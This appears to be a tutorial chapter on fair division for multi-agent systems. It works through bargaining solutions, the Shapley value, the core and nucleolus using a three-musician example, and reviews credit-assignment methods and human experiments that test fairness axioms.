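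### Fair on average or in each episode

Each episode ends at (4, 1) or (2, 2), and the payoffs (3, 1.5) are only an average over many episodes. Nash accepted this and remarked that a fair bargain may be an agreement to let chance decide who benefits. That may satisfy two companies whose agents meet a thousand times a day, but it is harder to accept if the episode is a single allocation of a hospital bed.

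The distinction also matters in code. The Nash solution maximises the product of the average payoffs, but a program that multiplies the payoffs at the end of each episode and then averages the results maximises the average product instead. In the running example, both outcomes have a product of 4, so the average product is 4 for every p and the agents would have no reason to prefer the fair coin. Only the utilitarian solution is unaffected by this mistake, because the average of the sums equals the sum of the averages.

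Insisting on fairness in each episode can lower every agent's average payoff. Suppose the agents are equally likely to face the original game or its mirror image, where both playing B gives payoffs of (1, 4). The egalitarian solution, applied to each game separately, gives (2, 2) every time. But if the agents settle on a policy before they know which game they will face, they can agree always to play B, and each will average 2.5. The Nash solution gives each agent an average of 2.25 when applied game by game and 2.5 when applied to the whole policy. The utilitarian solution gives 2.5 either way. Roger Myerson proved in 1981 that this kind of consistency over time, for lotteries over future bargaining problems, singles out the utilitarian solution.

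In this example, planning over many episodes therefore gives each agent, on average, half a unit more per episode than applying the egalitarian division to each game separately. But each agent has to accept a payoff of 1 about half the time and trust that the roles will even out. An agent that plays only a few episodes, or nearly always gets the worse role, may never receive the average payoff. Before computing any of the four solutions, the designer has to decide over what period payoffs may balance, because that period determines which payoffs count as feasible.

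## Compute each member's share of a team's result

The bargaining solutions cover only the cases where everyone agrees or everyone falls back to the disagreement point. In a team of three or more, some members may be able to manage without the others, and what they could earn that way affects what each can reasonably ask for. Cooperative game theory records this in a characteristic function, a table of what each coalition (any group of players, from a single player to the whole team) can earn alone. One number per coalition is enough because the theory assumes members can split their earnings in any proportion, as they can with money.

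de Clippel and Rozen (2019), in *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, use the example of three musicians who can play at an event as a trio or a duo. The trio would collect $900. Musicians 1 and 2 would collect $800 as a duo, musicians 1 and 3 would collect $600, and musicians 2 and 3 would collect $400. Nobody pays for a soloist. If the trio plays, how should the three split the $900?

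### The average over all orders of joining

Under the Shapley value, each player receives the average of what they add across all the orders in which the players could join. Suppose the musicians arrive one at a time and each receives the amount they add to the group's fee. If they arrive in the order 1, 2, 3, which is one of six possible orders, musician 1 adds nothing, musician 2 adds 800 and musician 3 adds the last 100.

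| Order of joining | Musician 1 adds | Musician 2 adds | Musician 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 800 | 100 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 300 | 600 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 800 | 0 | 100 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 500 | 0 | 400 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 600 | 300 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 500 | 400 | 0 |
| Average | 400 | 300 | 200 |

The general formula groups together the orders in which the same players arrive before player i. Write v(S) for what coalition S can earn, |S| for its number of members and n for the number of players:

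φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summed over every coalition S that does not contain i.

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. For musician 1, it is 1/3 when nobody else has arrived, 1/6 in each of the two cases where one other musician has arrived, and 1/3 when both have. The sum is 0/3 + 800/6 + 600/6 + 500/3 = 400.

d'Eon and Larson (2020), in *Testing Axioms Against Human Reward Divisions in Cooperative Games*, list the four axioms that single out this division:

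- Efficiency: the shares add up to what the whole team earns.
- Symmetry: two players who would add the same amount to every coalition get equal shares.
- Null player: a player who never adds anything gets nothing.
- Additivity: if the team plays two games, each player's share of the combined earnings is the sum of that player's shares in the two games.

Only one division satisfies all four axioms, and we can show this by rebuilding the musicians' table from simpler games. In each simple game, a named group earns a fixed amount if all its members are present and nothing otherwise. The first three games pay 800 to musicians 1 and 2, 600 to musicians 1 and 3, and 400 to musicians 2 and 3. Their sum gives every duo the right fee but gives the trio 1,800 instead of 900, so we add a fourth game in which the three together lose 900. Within each game, the group's members are interchangeable and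 must share equally, while anyone outside the group is a null player and gets nothing. Adding the shares gives musician 1 400 + 300 − 300 = 400, musician 2 400 + 200 − 300 = 300, and musician 3 300 + 200 − 300 = 200. We can build any characteristic function this way, so the axioms fix the division in every game.

This argument depends mostly on additivity, which is the hardest of the four to recognise as a principle of fairness. Additivity means that the musicians' total pay must be the same whether they settle up after each concert or once a year.

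### A division that no pair would leave

The Shapley value gives musicians 1 and 2 a total of 700, but they could earn 800 as a duo. The Shapley division is therefore outside the core, which is the set of divisions that no coalition could improve on by leaving.

To find the core, we check each pair. Musicians 1 and 2 must get at least 800, which leaves at most 100 for musician 3. Musicians 1 and 3 must get at least 600, which leaves at most 300 for musician 2. Musicians 2 and 3 must get at least 400, which leaves at most 500 for musician 1. These maximums add up to 900, the total to be divided, so each musician must get their maximum. The core is the single point (500, 300, 100).

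If the first pair broke away from the Shapley division, their new agreement could also fail. If they split their 800 into 450 for musician 1 and 350 for musician 2, musician 3 would have nothing, and could offer 500 to musician 1 to form a different duo and keep 100. At (500, 300, 100), nobody can make an offer like this that leaves both sides better off.

The core depends on the trio's fee. If the trio earned 890, the ceilings would be 490, 290 and 90, which add up to only 870. The core would then be empty, because some pair could do better alone however the three split the money. If the trio earned more than 900, the core would contain many divisions. Each musician's Shapley value grows by a third of the extra money, so the Shapley division enters the core once the fee reaches 1,050. At that fee the division is (450, 350, 250), and the first pair gets the 800 it could earn alone.

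*A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment* (2025) starts from convex games, where the Shapley value is always in the core. A game is convex if a player always adds at least as much to a larger coalition as to a smaller one within it. The musicians' game is not convex because musician 2 adds 800 to musician 1 alone but 300 to musicians 1 and 3 together.

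The nucleolus gives an answer even when the core is empty. A coalition's complaint is what it could earn alone minus what its members receive. The nucleolus makes the largest complaint as small as possible, then the second largest, and so on. If the core is not empty, it contains the nucleolus, so with a fee of 900 the nucleolus is also (500, 300, 100). With a fee of 890, the nucleolus is about (496.67, 296.67, 96.67), and each pair receives about 6.67 less than it could earn alone.

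### Rules that share more equally

Equal division gives each musician 300, regardless of what the duos could earn. An egalitarian Shapley value averages the Shapley value and equal division, with weights α and 1 − α. With α = 1/2, the musicians receive 350, 300 and 250.

The solidarity value uses the same weights as the Shapley formula, but replaces what a player adds to a coalition with the average of what all its members add. In a duo, each member adds the whole fee, so the average is the fee itself. In the trio, the members add 500, 300 and 100, for an average of 300. Musician 1 therefore gets 800/6 + 600/6 + 300/3, or about 333. (In this game, that is the same as an egalitarian Shapley value with α = 1/3, but the two can differ when soloists earn something.)

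| | Musician 1 | Musician 2 | Musician 3 | What the first pair loses by staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core and nucleolus | 500 | 300 | 100 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 400 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| Egalitarian Shapley, α = 1/2 | 350 | 300 | 250 | 150 |
| Solidarity value | 333 | 300 | 267 | 167 |
| Equal division | 300 | 300 | 300 | 200 |

Musician 2 gets 300 under every rule, so the choice of rule affects only how musicians 1 and 3 divide the other 600. This pattern is specific to this example. de Clippel and Rozen show that when three players earn nothing alone and the core is a single point, the Shapley value is halfway between that point and equal division.

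Equal division, the egalitarian Shapley values and the solidarity value all satisfy efficiency, symmetry and additivity. They differ from the Shapley value in how they treat a null player, a member who adds nothing to any group. Suppose musicians 1 and 2 earned 600 with or without musician 3, and the other duos earned nothing. Musician 3 would get nothing under the Shapley value, about 133 under the solidarity value and 200 under equal division.

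### Desert, stability and the right to leave

The Shapley value rewards contribution, and musician 3 raises the fee in four of the six orders. The core gives every group at least what it could earn on its own. Garrido-Merchán shows that this can be harsh, using a market where two people each own a left glove, a third owns a right glove, and a matched pair is worth 1. The only division in the core gives everything to the owner of the right glove, because the other two can replace each other. The Shapley value gives each owner of a left glove 1/6.

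The core can be defended on moral grounds as well as practical ones. De Clippel and Rozen point out that paying a group less than it could earn alone can be seen as taking something that belongs to it. The Shapley value is also open to a fairness objection because, like the bargaining solutions, it does not distinguish effort from luck.

A designer first needs to know whether the members can leave and take their earning power with them. If one company owns all three agents, no pair will leave, so the designer can divide the credit by contribution or in any other way. If three companies own them, the Shapley division may cause the first pair to leave, which would reduce the total from 900 to 800. The designer could pay (500, 300, 100) instead, or keep the Shapley division and change the game, either by charging the first pair at least 100 for leaving or by finding a sponsor who adds 150 to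 the trio's fee.

The rules for making and ending agreements also affect each member's share. *Does the grand coalition form?* (Heitzig, 2026) models players who can sign agreements, extend them to others and end them. Those who sign a new agreement share only what it adds to the existing situation, so the order of signing affects what each player gets. If musicians 1 and 2 already had a duo paying them 400 each, and all three then shared the extra 100 equally, they would get about 433, 433 and 33.

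Heitzig proves that once the players reach an agreement covering everyone, it is never dissolved, even if any one member has the right to end it, because players who stood to gain from leaving would not have signed. Three players reach such an agreement with probability one. With four or more, it is not yet known whether players could keep forming and ending smaller agreements forever. The problem is harder for patient players, who lose little by holding out for a better division. Heitzig notes that automated negotiators are close to this case because each exchange takes them only seconds.

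The Shapley value also suits agents that keep improving, because if one coalition can earn more and nothing else changes, every member's share rises. De Clippel and Rozen cite a 1985 example by Peyton Young in which divisions in the core lack this property. A designer who wants agents to develop their joint skills should check that the payment rule does not penalise them for doing so.

### Credit for learning is a different problem from pay

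Credit assignment gives each agent a signal that reflects its own part in the team's result, either replacing a shared reward or adding to it, so that the agent can learn faster. A common method is the difference reward, which is the team's return minus what the return would have been if this agent had taken some default action and the others had acted as they did.

Garrido-Merchán shows that the difference reward is a single term of the Shapley sum, the one in which the agent joins last. The musicians' difference rewards are 500, 300 and 100, which match the core only because they add up to 900. In one of Garrido-Merchán's examples, the difference rewards are 6, 6 and 3, which add up to 15, more than the 14 the team earns. The total can also fall far short of what the team produces. If either of two robots could finish a job worth 10 alone, each gets a difference reward of 0 but a Shapley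 value of 5.

This would be a serious fault in a payment rule, but the difference reward is still a good learning signal. The amount subtracted does not depend on the agent's own action, so a change of action that raises its difference reward by 1 also raises the team's return by 1. Agents therefore have the same incentives as under a shared reward, with less noise from the other agents' actions.

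The Shapley value does not have this property. With two agents, each one's Shapley value is half of what it could earn alone plus half of what it adds by joining the other agent. Suppose agent 1 discovers an action that would raise its solo earnings by 4 but lower the team's return by 2. Its Shapley value rises by 4/2 − 2/2 = 1, so if agent 1 were rewarded with its Shapley value, it would learn to take the action and lower the team's return.

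Papers on credit assignment do not always distinguish the Shapley value from a difference reward. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) trains a language model to act as a planner and several workers, using a credit signal it describes as based on the Shapley value. To score a worker, the method masks that worker's contribution and checks whether the final answer is still correct. This compares the full team with the team minus one, so it is in effect a difference reward. If two workers each find the fact that the planner needs, masking either one changes nothing, and neither gets any credit from this part of the reward. The method still averaged 32.56 across four benchmarks, against 30.81 for the best competing method.

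*An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the axioms more directly, to train agents that have to work with teammates the designer does not control. It turns efficiency, symmetry and linearity (a stronger form of additivity) into constraints on what the agents learn. To enforce efficiency, for example, it adjusts each agent's reward so that the agents' estimated values add up to the team's. The researchers also trained a version without the efficiency constraint.

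Agents trained with all three constraints generally did better when their teammates used familiar algorithms but had learned different conventions. The version without the efficiency constraint did as well or better in most cases with types of teammates that had not appeared in training. This finding is useful for learning but doesn't apply to pay, because the shares have to add up to the amount available. In general, even if a credit signal speeds up training, that is no evidence that anyone should be paid in proportion to it.

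### Coalitions that never formed

Three musicians can form seven coalitions, and 20 agents can form more than a million. Computing each coalition's value in the characteristic function may require doing a training run or solving a hard optimisation problem. *Fair Collaborative Vehicle Routing* (Mak, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studies hauliers who save money by delivering each other's parcels. Calculating a group's savings requires planning its routes, which is hard even for one group, so methods that need every group's savings become impractical beyond about six hauliers.

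The usual remedy is to draw joining orders at random and average what each player adds. If all players' estimates use the same orders, the estimated shares always add up to the team's total. Musician 1's additions in the six orders have a standard deviation of $300, so the standard error of the estimate after m random orders is $300/√m, which is $30 after 100 orders and $3 after 10,000. Halving the error takes four times as many orders. Getting within $10 of the true share with 95% confidence takes about 3,500 orders. For a team of 20 with a similar spread, this means evaluating at most 70,000 coalitions instead of a million.

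More sampling does not correct wrong coalition values, and most coalitions have never worked together. A simulator can replace the missing agents with a default policy, but the result depends on that policy, and the remaining agents have practised only as part of the full team. Suppose we remove musician 3 from a rehearsed trio and find that the other two can earn 650. After rehearsing as a duo, they would earn 800. The Shapley value based on the 650 estimate is (375, 275, 250). This gives the first pair exactly 650, so the division looks stable, but the pair could gain 150 by leaving and rehearsing as a duo. For payments between separate owners, the designer should therefore retrain at least the coalitions that could realistically break away.

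In long tasks, the agents may not be able to judge contributions either. In *Shapley-Coop* (2025), self-interested language-model agents bargain over payments based on their estimated contributions. The paper acknowledges that an agent often cannot tell right away what its contribution will be worth later, which makes it hard to measure Shapley values directly.

A coalition's value can also depend on what the other players do. If musicians 1 and 2 left as a duo and musician 3 found a new partner to compete for the same event, the duo might not get its 800. A characteristic function can't represent this, because it gives each coalition only one value. Heitzig instead gives each coalition a separate value for every way the other players might organise themselves.

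### Agents that negotiate their own teams

Some researchers let the agents divide the reward themselves, then compare the outcome with the Shapley value. An early study, *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bachrach, Everett and colleagues, 2020), gave each of five agents a weight, usually around 6. A team needed a total weight of 15 to earn a fixed reward. In each round, a randomly chosen agent proposed a team and a split. If all the proposed members accepted, they received their shares and the others got nothing. If any refused, the game either continued to another round or, with some probability, ended with no reward for anyone. The agents learned over 500,000 games, each trying only to increase its own reward.

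In such a game, an agent's Shapley value depends on how often it can complete a team, which may have little to do with its weight. Bachrach and colleagues illustrate this with a parliament in which three parties have 49, 49 and 2 seats, and 50 seats are needed to govern. Any two parties together have enough, so all three have a Shapley value of 1/3.

On average, the trained agents earned close to their Shapley values. When some agents were in a much stronger or weaker position than others, earnings were more equal than the Shapley values, and telling the agents everyone's Shapley values did not remove this difference. In a second version, the agents had to move to a meeting place before they could form a team, and the agent with the largest weight earned much less when it started far away.

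These results support the Shapley value less strongly than they appear to. In many of the games, the agents had similar power, so each one's Shapley value was near a fifth of the reward, about what equal division would give. The two rules make clearly different predictions only when power is unequal, and in those games the agents' earnings fell short of the Shapley prediction. Bachrach and colleagues also found that a hand-written bot aiming for shares in proportion to Shapley values earned 18.5% of the reward, while a learning agent in its position earned 20.3%. But the bot turned down half of the offers that exactly met its target, so its poor result may be only weak evidence against the target.

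Mak and colleagues later used a similar approach for their hauliers. In one example, all three hauliers together save 0.88, the first two save 0.76, and the other pairs save 0.24 and 0.01. An equal split gives each haulier 0.29, but the first two could leave together and get 0.38 each. The Shapley value is about (0.46, 0.34, 0.08), which gives the first two more than 0.76 together, so in this case rewarding contribution also keeps the team together. The trained agents saw the delivery locations but not what each coalition would save. They agreed on splits that correlated well with the Shapley value, and the method cut computing time by 88%. A haulier that wanted to dispute its share would still need the coalition values.

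It is often unclear whether the largest team of language-model agents is worth forming. In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) let older models such as GPT-4 and Llama-3 choose their teams, with equal shares within each team, and counted a grouping as stable if no single agent preferred to move. With a prompt that led the agents through comparing their options, 73.2% of the groupings were stable, compared with 41.8% under a standard prompt. But a grouping can be stable without the agents benefiting from teamwork. In the paper's worked example, a pair of agents is worth 0.21 and all three together are worth 0.07. By the same formula, each agent would be worth at least 0.30 alone, so the stable outcome is for every agent to work alone.

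*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) compares pairs of different language models with the same models working alone on 32 tasks. For all six pairings, the pair's result was lower than the sum of the two solo results on most tasks. With two players, each one's Shapley value is its solo result plus half of whatever the pair gains or loses relative to that sum, so on those tasks both models' shares were below their solo results. The sum is a demanding standard when both models attempt the same task, because two models that each succeed 70% of the time cannot succeed 140% of the time together. The paper's main measure is more informative because it counts a loss only when the pair does worse than its better member would alone. In that case, the designer should use the better model by itself, and there is no joint gain to divide.

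## Test the axioms against what people choose

A designer who has chosen a solution because of its axioms can check whether people divide gains as those axioms require. Some experimenters have tested this by letting participants bargain for their own money, which shows what agreements people will accept. Others have asked participants with nothing at stake to divide money among other people, which comes closer to showing what they think is fair.

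### Two farmers and 150 hens

Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, had 210 participants in Paris and Tokyo bargain in pairs, playing the owners of imaginary chicken farms. Each pair had five minutes to divide 150 hens and could send messages and make as many offers as they liked. If they failed to agree, each farmer kept a fixed number of hens. A hen laid one or two eggs, depending on the farm, and the experimenters paid one euro cent or one yen per egg. Both farmers could see how much each would earn from any division. Participants bargained in 12 different situations, with a new partner in each.

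Two of the situations test scale invariance. In both, each farmer keeps 30 hens if talks fail. When every hen lays one egg, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions give each farmer 75 hens, and 94 of the 105 pairs agreed on equal numbers. Doubling the eggs from one farmer's hens only changes the units of that farmer's income, so scale invariance implies that the division of hens should stay the same. Instead, the most common agreement gave 50 hens to the farmer with the better hens and 100 to the other, so that each earned 100. Across all the situations, farmers whose hens laid an extra egg got about 16 fewer hens.

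Other axioms did better. Pairs reached agreement 86% of the time, and 99% of the agreements divided all the hens, as Pareto-optimality requires. Navarro and Veszteg used a tax on high incomes to test the two axioms over which the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions part. A tax that ruled out only divisions that pairs were not choosing anyway made no significant difference, in line with independence of irrelevant alternatives. A tax that put the usual agreement out of reach cost the taxed farmer about 11 units of income and earned the other about 10, in line with individual monotonicity. People's agreements therefore fitted both of the disputed axioms and broke one that the two solutions share. (The support for independence is modest, since a pair that always equalises incomes will ignore any tax that leaves the equal division available.)

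Nash's scale invariance axiom is about utility, but the experimenters changed amounts of money, so the result doesn't refute it. If people dislike earning more than their partners, their incomes are an imperfect measure of their utility. The farmers could also compare incomes easily, and Navarro and Veszteg point to earlier experiments in which the tendency towards equal payoffs seemed to depend on what bargainers knew about each other's payoffs. The result therefore applies to payoffs in money, not to arbitrary training rewards.

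### What people will pay for equality

In five of the situations, equal incomes would give one farmer less than walking away would. The deal-me-out solution divides payoffs equally unless one party would do better by refusing, in which case that party gets exactly its disagreement payoff and the other gets the rest. In one situation, the farmers would earn 180 and 30 if talks failed, or 100 each if they equalised their incomes. Deal-me-out gives them 180 and 60, while the Nash solution gives them 210 and 45.

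Many pairs chose equality even when it cost the favoured farmer money, but fewer did so as the cost rose.

| Favoured farmer's income if talks fail | Income under equal division | Share given up | Agreements that equalised incomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 or 90 | 100 or 75 | 17% | 32% |
| 180 | 100 | 44% | about 19% |
| 180 | 68 | 62% | none |

Other pairs settled somewhere between equality and the favoured farmer's fallback. In the situation with fallbacks of 180 and 30, 52% of the agreements gave someone less than their fallback, violating individual rationality, which Nash and his successors treated as too obvious to argue for. Often the farmer with the weaker fallback had opened by proposing equal incomes and refused to take less. Such refusals could also prevent an agreement. In 64% of the pairs that failed to agree, the farmer with the weaker fallback turned down a smaller income than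 the partner's, even when the partner's first offer was better than no agreement.

The sums in the Paris experiment were small. Equality cost the favoured farmer 15 or 20 cents in the cheapest cases, 80 cents in the middle ones and just over a euro in the case where nobody chose it. The percentage and the amount rose together, so we cannot tell which people cared about. If thousands of euros were at stake, people might give up on equality at a much lower percentage.

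The rule that best describes the agreements depends on the measure of fit. Equal division matched 45.5% of them exactly and deal-me-out matched 43.0%, compared with 27.7% for the Nash solution and 12.7% for Kalai-Smorodinsky. (The figures overlap because the rules often coincide.) By average distance between predicted and actual outcomes, deal-me-out came closest at 11.7, followed by the egalitarian solution at 15.2, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions at 17.3 each, and equal division at 20.6. Equal division was the most common agreement, but pairs that rejected it often ended up far from it. When Navarro and Veszteg repeated the experiment with 84 new participants and plain tokens instead of hens, deal-me-out again had clearly the smallest average distance.

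In the Bach and Stravinsky game, deal-me-out gives (2, 2), since equal payoffs leave both agents better off than failing to coordinate. If agent 1 can earn 2 elsewhere, the Nash solution moves to (4, 1), but deal-me-out stays at (2, 2) because agent 1 would gain nothing by leaving. The deal-me-out division changes only when the outside option is worth more than 2. If it is worth 3, for example, the division is (3, 1.5). Many human partners will probably refuse if a negotiating agent insists on the Nash division whenever it has an outside option.

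### Judges with nothing at stake

What bargainers agree to depends partly on their bargaining power. De Clippel and Rozen, who devised the musicians' example, removed that influence by asking participants to act as judges and divide money among three other people. For each of seven tables of coalition earnings, a judge decided how the three should share their joint earnings. Judges received a dollar per decision, whatever they chose, and one randomly chosen decision determined the recipients' pay.

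The recipients held baskets of imaginary objects, such as a left shoe or a bicycle wheel, and each basket had value only when combined with another recipient's. In one version of the experiment, recipients won the objects by answering quiz questions, while in another the experimenters handed out the same baskets at random. A separate group of judges read about the musicians instead and divided hypothetical fees.

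The judges' average choices lay close to the straight line between equal division and the Shapley value. The best-fitting weight on the Shapley value was 37% for both earned baskets and baskets received by luck, and 61% for the musicians. One of the basket games used the musicians' numbers divided by ten, so the table below multiplies the choices in that game by ten to compare all the versions on a fee of $900.

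| | Musician 1 | Musician 2 | Musician 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture with 37% weight on the Shapley value | 337 | 300 | 263 |
| Average choice, earned baskets | 340 | 290 | 269 |
| Average choice, random baskets | 338 | 300 | 262 |
| Mixture with 61% weight on the Shapley value | 361 | 300 | 239 |
| Average choice, musicians' story | 374 | 296 | 231 |

Surprisingly, earning the baskets made no difference. Judges may reward contribution whatever its source, or they may have treated the quiz results as luck too, since they did not know how hard the quiz was or how the answers turned into earnings. It is also unclear why the musicians' story moved people towards the Shapley value, because the story replaced an abstract setting with a professional one, multiplied the sums by ten and removed the real recipients.

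The judges' average choices closely matched additivity. Two games differed only in that the three recipients together earned $30 more in one of them, which should add $10 to each share. In the quiz version, the average shares rose by $10.01, $10.15 and $9.84. But the judges' choices violated the null player axiom. Musician 3 contributes nothing when musicians 1 and 2 can earn $600 with or without a third player, yet the judges gave musician 3 an average of $95, and only 27% gave nothing.

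The averages hide a lot of disagreement. In the quiz version, the mixture explained 98% of the variation in average choices but only 30% of the variation in individual ones. A third of the judges (28 of 84) split the money equally whenever the total was divisible by three, and the others put an average weight of 52% on the Shapley value. When de Clippel and Rozen grouped the judges by whether their weight was closest to 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, about 38% were closest to 0, 27% to 1/3 and 24% to 2/3. A designer who programs a weight of 37% into a system is therefore adopting a compromise that most of the judges would not have chosen.

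### When players can earn something alone

None of these recipients or musicians could earn anything alone. d'Eon and Larson studied how people divide a reward when the recipients can. They hired online workers to divide 60 gold pieces among three fictional characters who play a video game together. For each game, the workers saw a table of what the characters could earn alone and in pairs. After removing careless answers, d'Eon and Larson had 75 participants in their first experiment and 74 in their second.

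The first experiment used games with identical Shapley values but different sources of advantage. In one game, player A could earn 40 alone, the others could earn 10 each, and every pair could earn 60. The Shapley value was (30, 15, 15), but 14 of the 75 participants chose a division close to (40, 10, 10). When A's advantage came partly from the pairs, only three did. At least a third of the participants chose equal division in every game.

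The second experiment used games in which solo earnings were a misleading measure of contribution. In one game, A could earn 10 alone and the others nothing, while A and B could earn 40 together, A and C 10, and B and C 20. A and B had the same Shapley value, 25, because B could earn more with C than A could, which offset A's solo earnings. Most participants still favoured A, choosing divisions that fell between an equal split and giving A everything.

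Participants usually respected symmetry, treating identical players alike in 87% of the relevant divisions. They gave a null player nothing in only 11% of divisions, and more often gave a small round amount, such as 5, 10 or 15, or the full equal share of 20. Unlike de Clippel and Rozen, d'Eon and Larson found that people's choices also violated additivity. They concluded that mixtures of equal division and the Shapley value describe those choices poorly.

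A little algebra explains much of the disagreement about mixtures. It applies to any three-player rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and additivity. If one player's solo earnings rise by a dollar and nothing else changes, that player's share changes by a fixed amount a, and each of the others' shares changes by −a/2 because the total to be divided stays the same. If a pair's earnings rise by a dollar, each member's share changes by a fixed amount b and the third player's by −2b. The Shapley value has a = 1/3 and b = 1/6. A mixture that gives the Shapley value weight w multiplies both numbers by w, so a is always twice b.

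When nobody can earn anything alone, a has no effect. Any value of b then corresponds to some weight w, so every rule that satisfies the three axioms looks like a mixture. De Clippel and Rozen proved this for games like theirs. When people can earn something alone, the value of a also matters, and a mixture cannot describe people for whom a is more than twice b.

d'Eon and Larson therefore tried a broader family of rules, the procedural values, in which a and b can vary separately. Even with a generous margin of error, these described only about 40% of participants, and most of those had divided equally in every game. A second parameter is not enough because additivity itself fails. In one series of games, the players could earn 20, 5 and 5 alone, then 25, 10 and 10, then 30, 15 and 15, with everything else unchanged. Raising everyone's solo earnings equally leaves the total as it was and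 favours nobody, so additivity and symmetry require the shares to stay the same. Across this series and a similar one, they did so in only 58% of comparisons, and equal divisions accounted for most of those. Perhaps participants were thinking in ratios. Player A starts with four times the solo earnings of the others and ends with only twice as much.

The two studies also used different participants and stories, which could explain some of the gap. But within d'Eon and Larson's study, workers made more unequal divisions when the players differed in solo earnings than when they differed in what pairs could earn. This suggests that solo earnings are the main reason for the gap, and that the 37% figure is most reliable for teams whose members can earn nothing alone.

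### Three players in a chat room

Newer experiments have again had people play three-player games with something to gain. Lu and Stancsics (2024), in *Characterizing Multiplayer Free-Form Bargaining*, had 144 students in Zurich bargain in groups of three. Each group had five minutes to divide up to 100 points by chat. All three players together could earn 100 points. One of them, the big player, could earn a smaller amount with either of the other two, who could earn nothing without the big player.

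| What the big player earns with one partner | Big player's Shapley value | Big player's nucleolus payoff | Big player's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37 | 33 | 34 |
| 30 | 43 | 33 | 35 |
| 90 | 63 | 90 | 41 |

Bargaining power mattered, but much less than either solution predicts. Equal or nearly equal splits were the most common outcome in every version. The big player got more than half only by leaving one partner out, which wasted at least 10 points. In a further version, one player added nothing to any group but still averaged about 20 points, and 48 of the 60 outcomes violated the null player axiom.

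Lu and Stancsics also asked the students whether they agreed with the axioms. Many rejected the null player axiom, consistent with their behaviour. Most supported linearity, although the average payoffs did not fit it. The students also strongly supported the idea behind the core, that no group should be able to do better by leaving, although outcomes almost always violated it when the big player could earn 90 with one partner. Students' answers had little connection with their own proposals. This may reflect confusion as much as hypocrisy, because the survey did not test whether the students understood the axioms.

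The bargaining procedure also affects what an experiment finds. *An experiment on the Nash program* (Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues, 2022) compared two procedures that should, in theory, give the same average payoffs, equal to the Shapley values. Players formed the full team more often when one of them proposed a complete division than when each demanded a share, but the full teams that formed through demands came closer to the Shapley value. *An experiment on demand commitment bargaining* (Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues, 2022) made smaller changes, varying the number of periods and the cost of delay in the demand procedure. The outcomes were similar even though theory predicted different ones.

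### Steps for testing an axiom

d'Eon and Larson argue that designers should test axioms against people's opinions and keep the ones that survive, even if the survivors do not determine a unique answer. A designer could repeat their approach, with some precautions that the other experiments suggest, as follows:

1. List the axioms behind the planned objective and turn each into a prediction about specific cases. To test additivity, for example, use two games that differ only by an equal rise in everyone's solo earnings.
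2. Ask people with no stake to divide the gains, rate proposed divisions or choose between pairs of them. Shuffle the order of the cases and the names of the players.
3. Decide in advance which answers to discard. d'Eon and Larson removed workers who spent less than five seconds on any game. De Clippel and Rozen dropped 12 of their 286 judges for dividing unequally among three identical players, which is a reasonable check for attention but makes the remaining judges look more faithful to symmetry.
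4. Count violations only where an axiom applies, and report people who always divide equally as a separate group. They satisfy symmetry and additivity without looking at the coalitions at all.
5. Measure how large the violations are. Giving a null player 5 pieces of gold out of 60 is a smaller departure than giving 20.
6. When an axiom fails, test a weaker one. Local monotonicity, for example, requires only that a player who always adds at least as much as another should not get less. In the second experiment, 96% of divisions satisfied it.
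7. Treat the surviving axioms as limits on acceptable outcomes, and let a person, a vote or a further criterion choose within them.

The surviving axioms may still allow many different divisions. For the musicians, local monotonicity requires only that musician 1 get at least as much as musician 2, and musician 2 at least as much as musician 3. The core, the Shapley value and equal division all satisfy this. The axiom would rule out paying musician 2 the most, but it would not settle the argument between musicians 1 and 3.

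The same steps work for other problems, such as allocating items that can't be split. Envy-freeness, a common axiom for these problems, requires that nobody prefer someone else's bundle to their own. Suppose a lamp is worth 60 to agent 1 and 40 to agent 2, while a chair is worth 40 to agent 1 and 45 to agent 2. Giving the lamp to agent 1 and the chair to agent 2 creates no envy, but the payoffs are unequal, 60 and 45. Swapping the items gives both agents 40, but each then prefers the other's item. Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe studied such conflicts in bargaining experiments published in 2009 and 2010. Their participants paid more attention to equality between people than to envy-freeness, and often settled on an equal division even when another would have made both better off. d'Eon and Larson cite this work as evidence that people's views of fairness seldom match envy-freeness.

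Small design choices can affect the results. One of d'Eon and Larson's participants explained that players of online games usually share loot equally whatever they contributed, so a story about merging companies might have produced different divisions. Rounding is another problem, because additivity is an exact equation and people like round numbers. In Lu and Stancsics's experiment, where 100 points would not divide evenly by three, 12 groups threw a point away to make the shares equal. Under a strict test, these outcomes violate efficiency just as one that wastes 10 points does. Using totals that divide evenly and allowing a small tolerance is sensible.

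Larger teams are harder to test, because a table of every coalition's earnings soon becomes too long to read. A designer would have to summarise the coalitions, and the summary could influence the answers. Samples also need to be large enough, since with 75 people giving one answer each, the margin of error on a percentage can reach 11 points.

The choice of participants may matter most. Students and online workers supplied nearly all of the data above, but societies can differ widely, as experiments with the ultimatum game show. In this game, one player proposes a split and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. According to Lu and Stancsics, proposers typically offer about 40% and responders often reject offers below 20%. But in a 2001 paper on 15 small-scale societies, Joseph Henrich and colleagues reported average offers ranging from 26% among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58%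 among the Lamalera of Indonesia. Offers tended to be higher where people traded more in markets and relied more on cooperation in their work. In 2010, Henrich and colleagues published further experiments with a revised design, and again found more equal offers where people bought more of their food. A fairness standard drawn from students in Paris, Tokyo and Zurich may therefore not suit a system used worldwide.

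### Should human practice set the standard?

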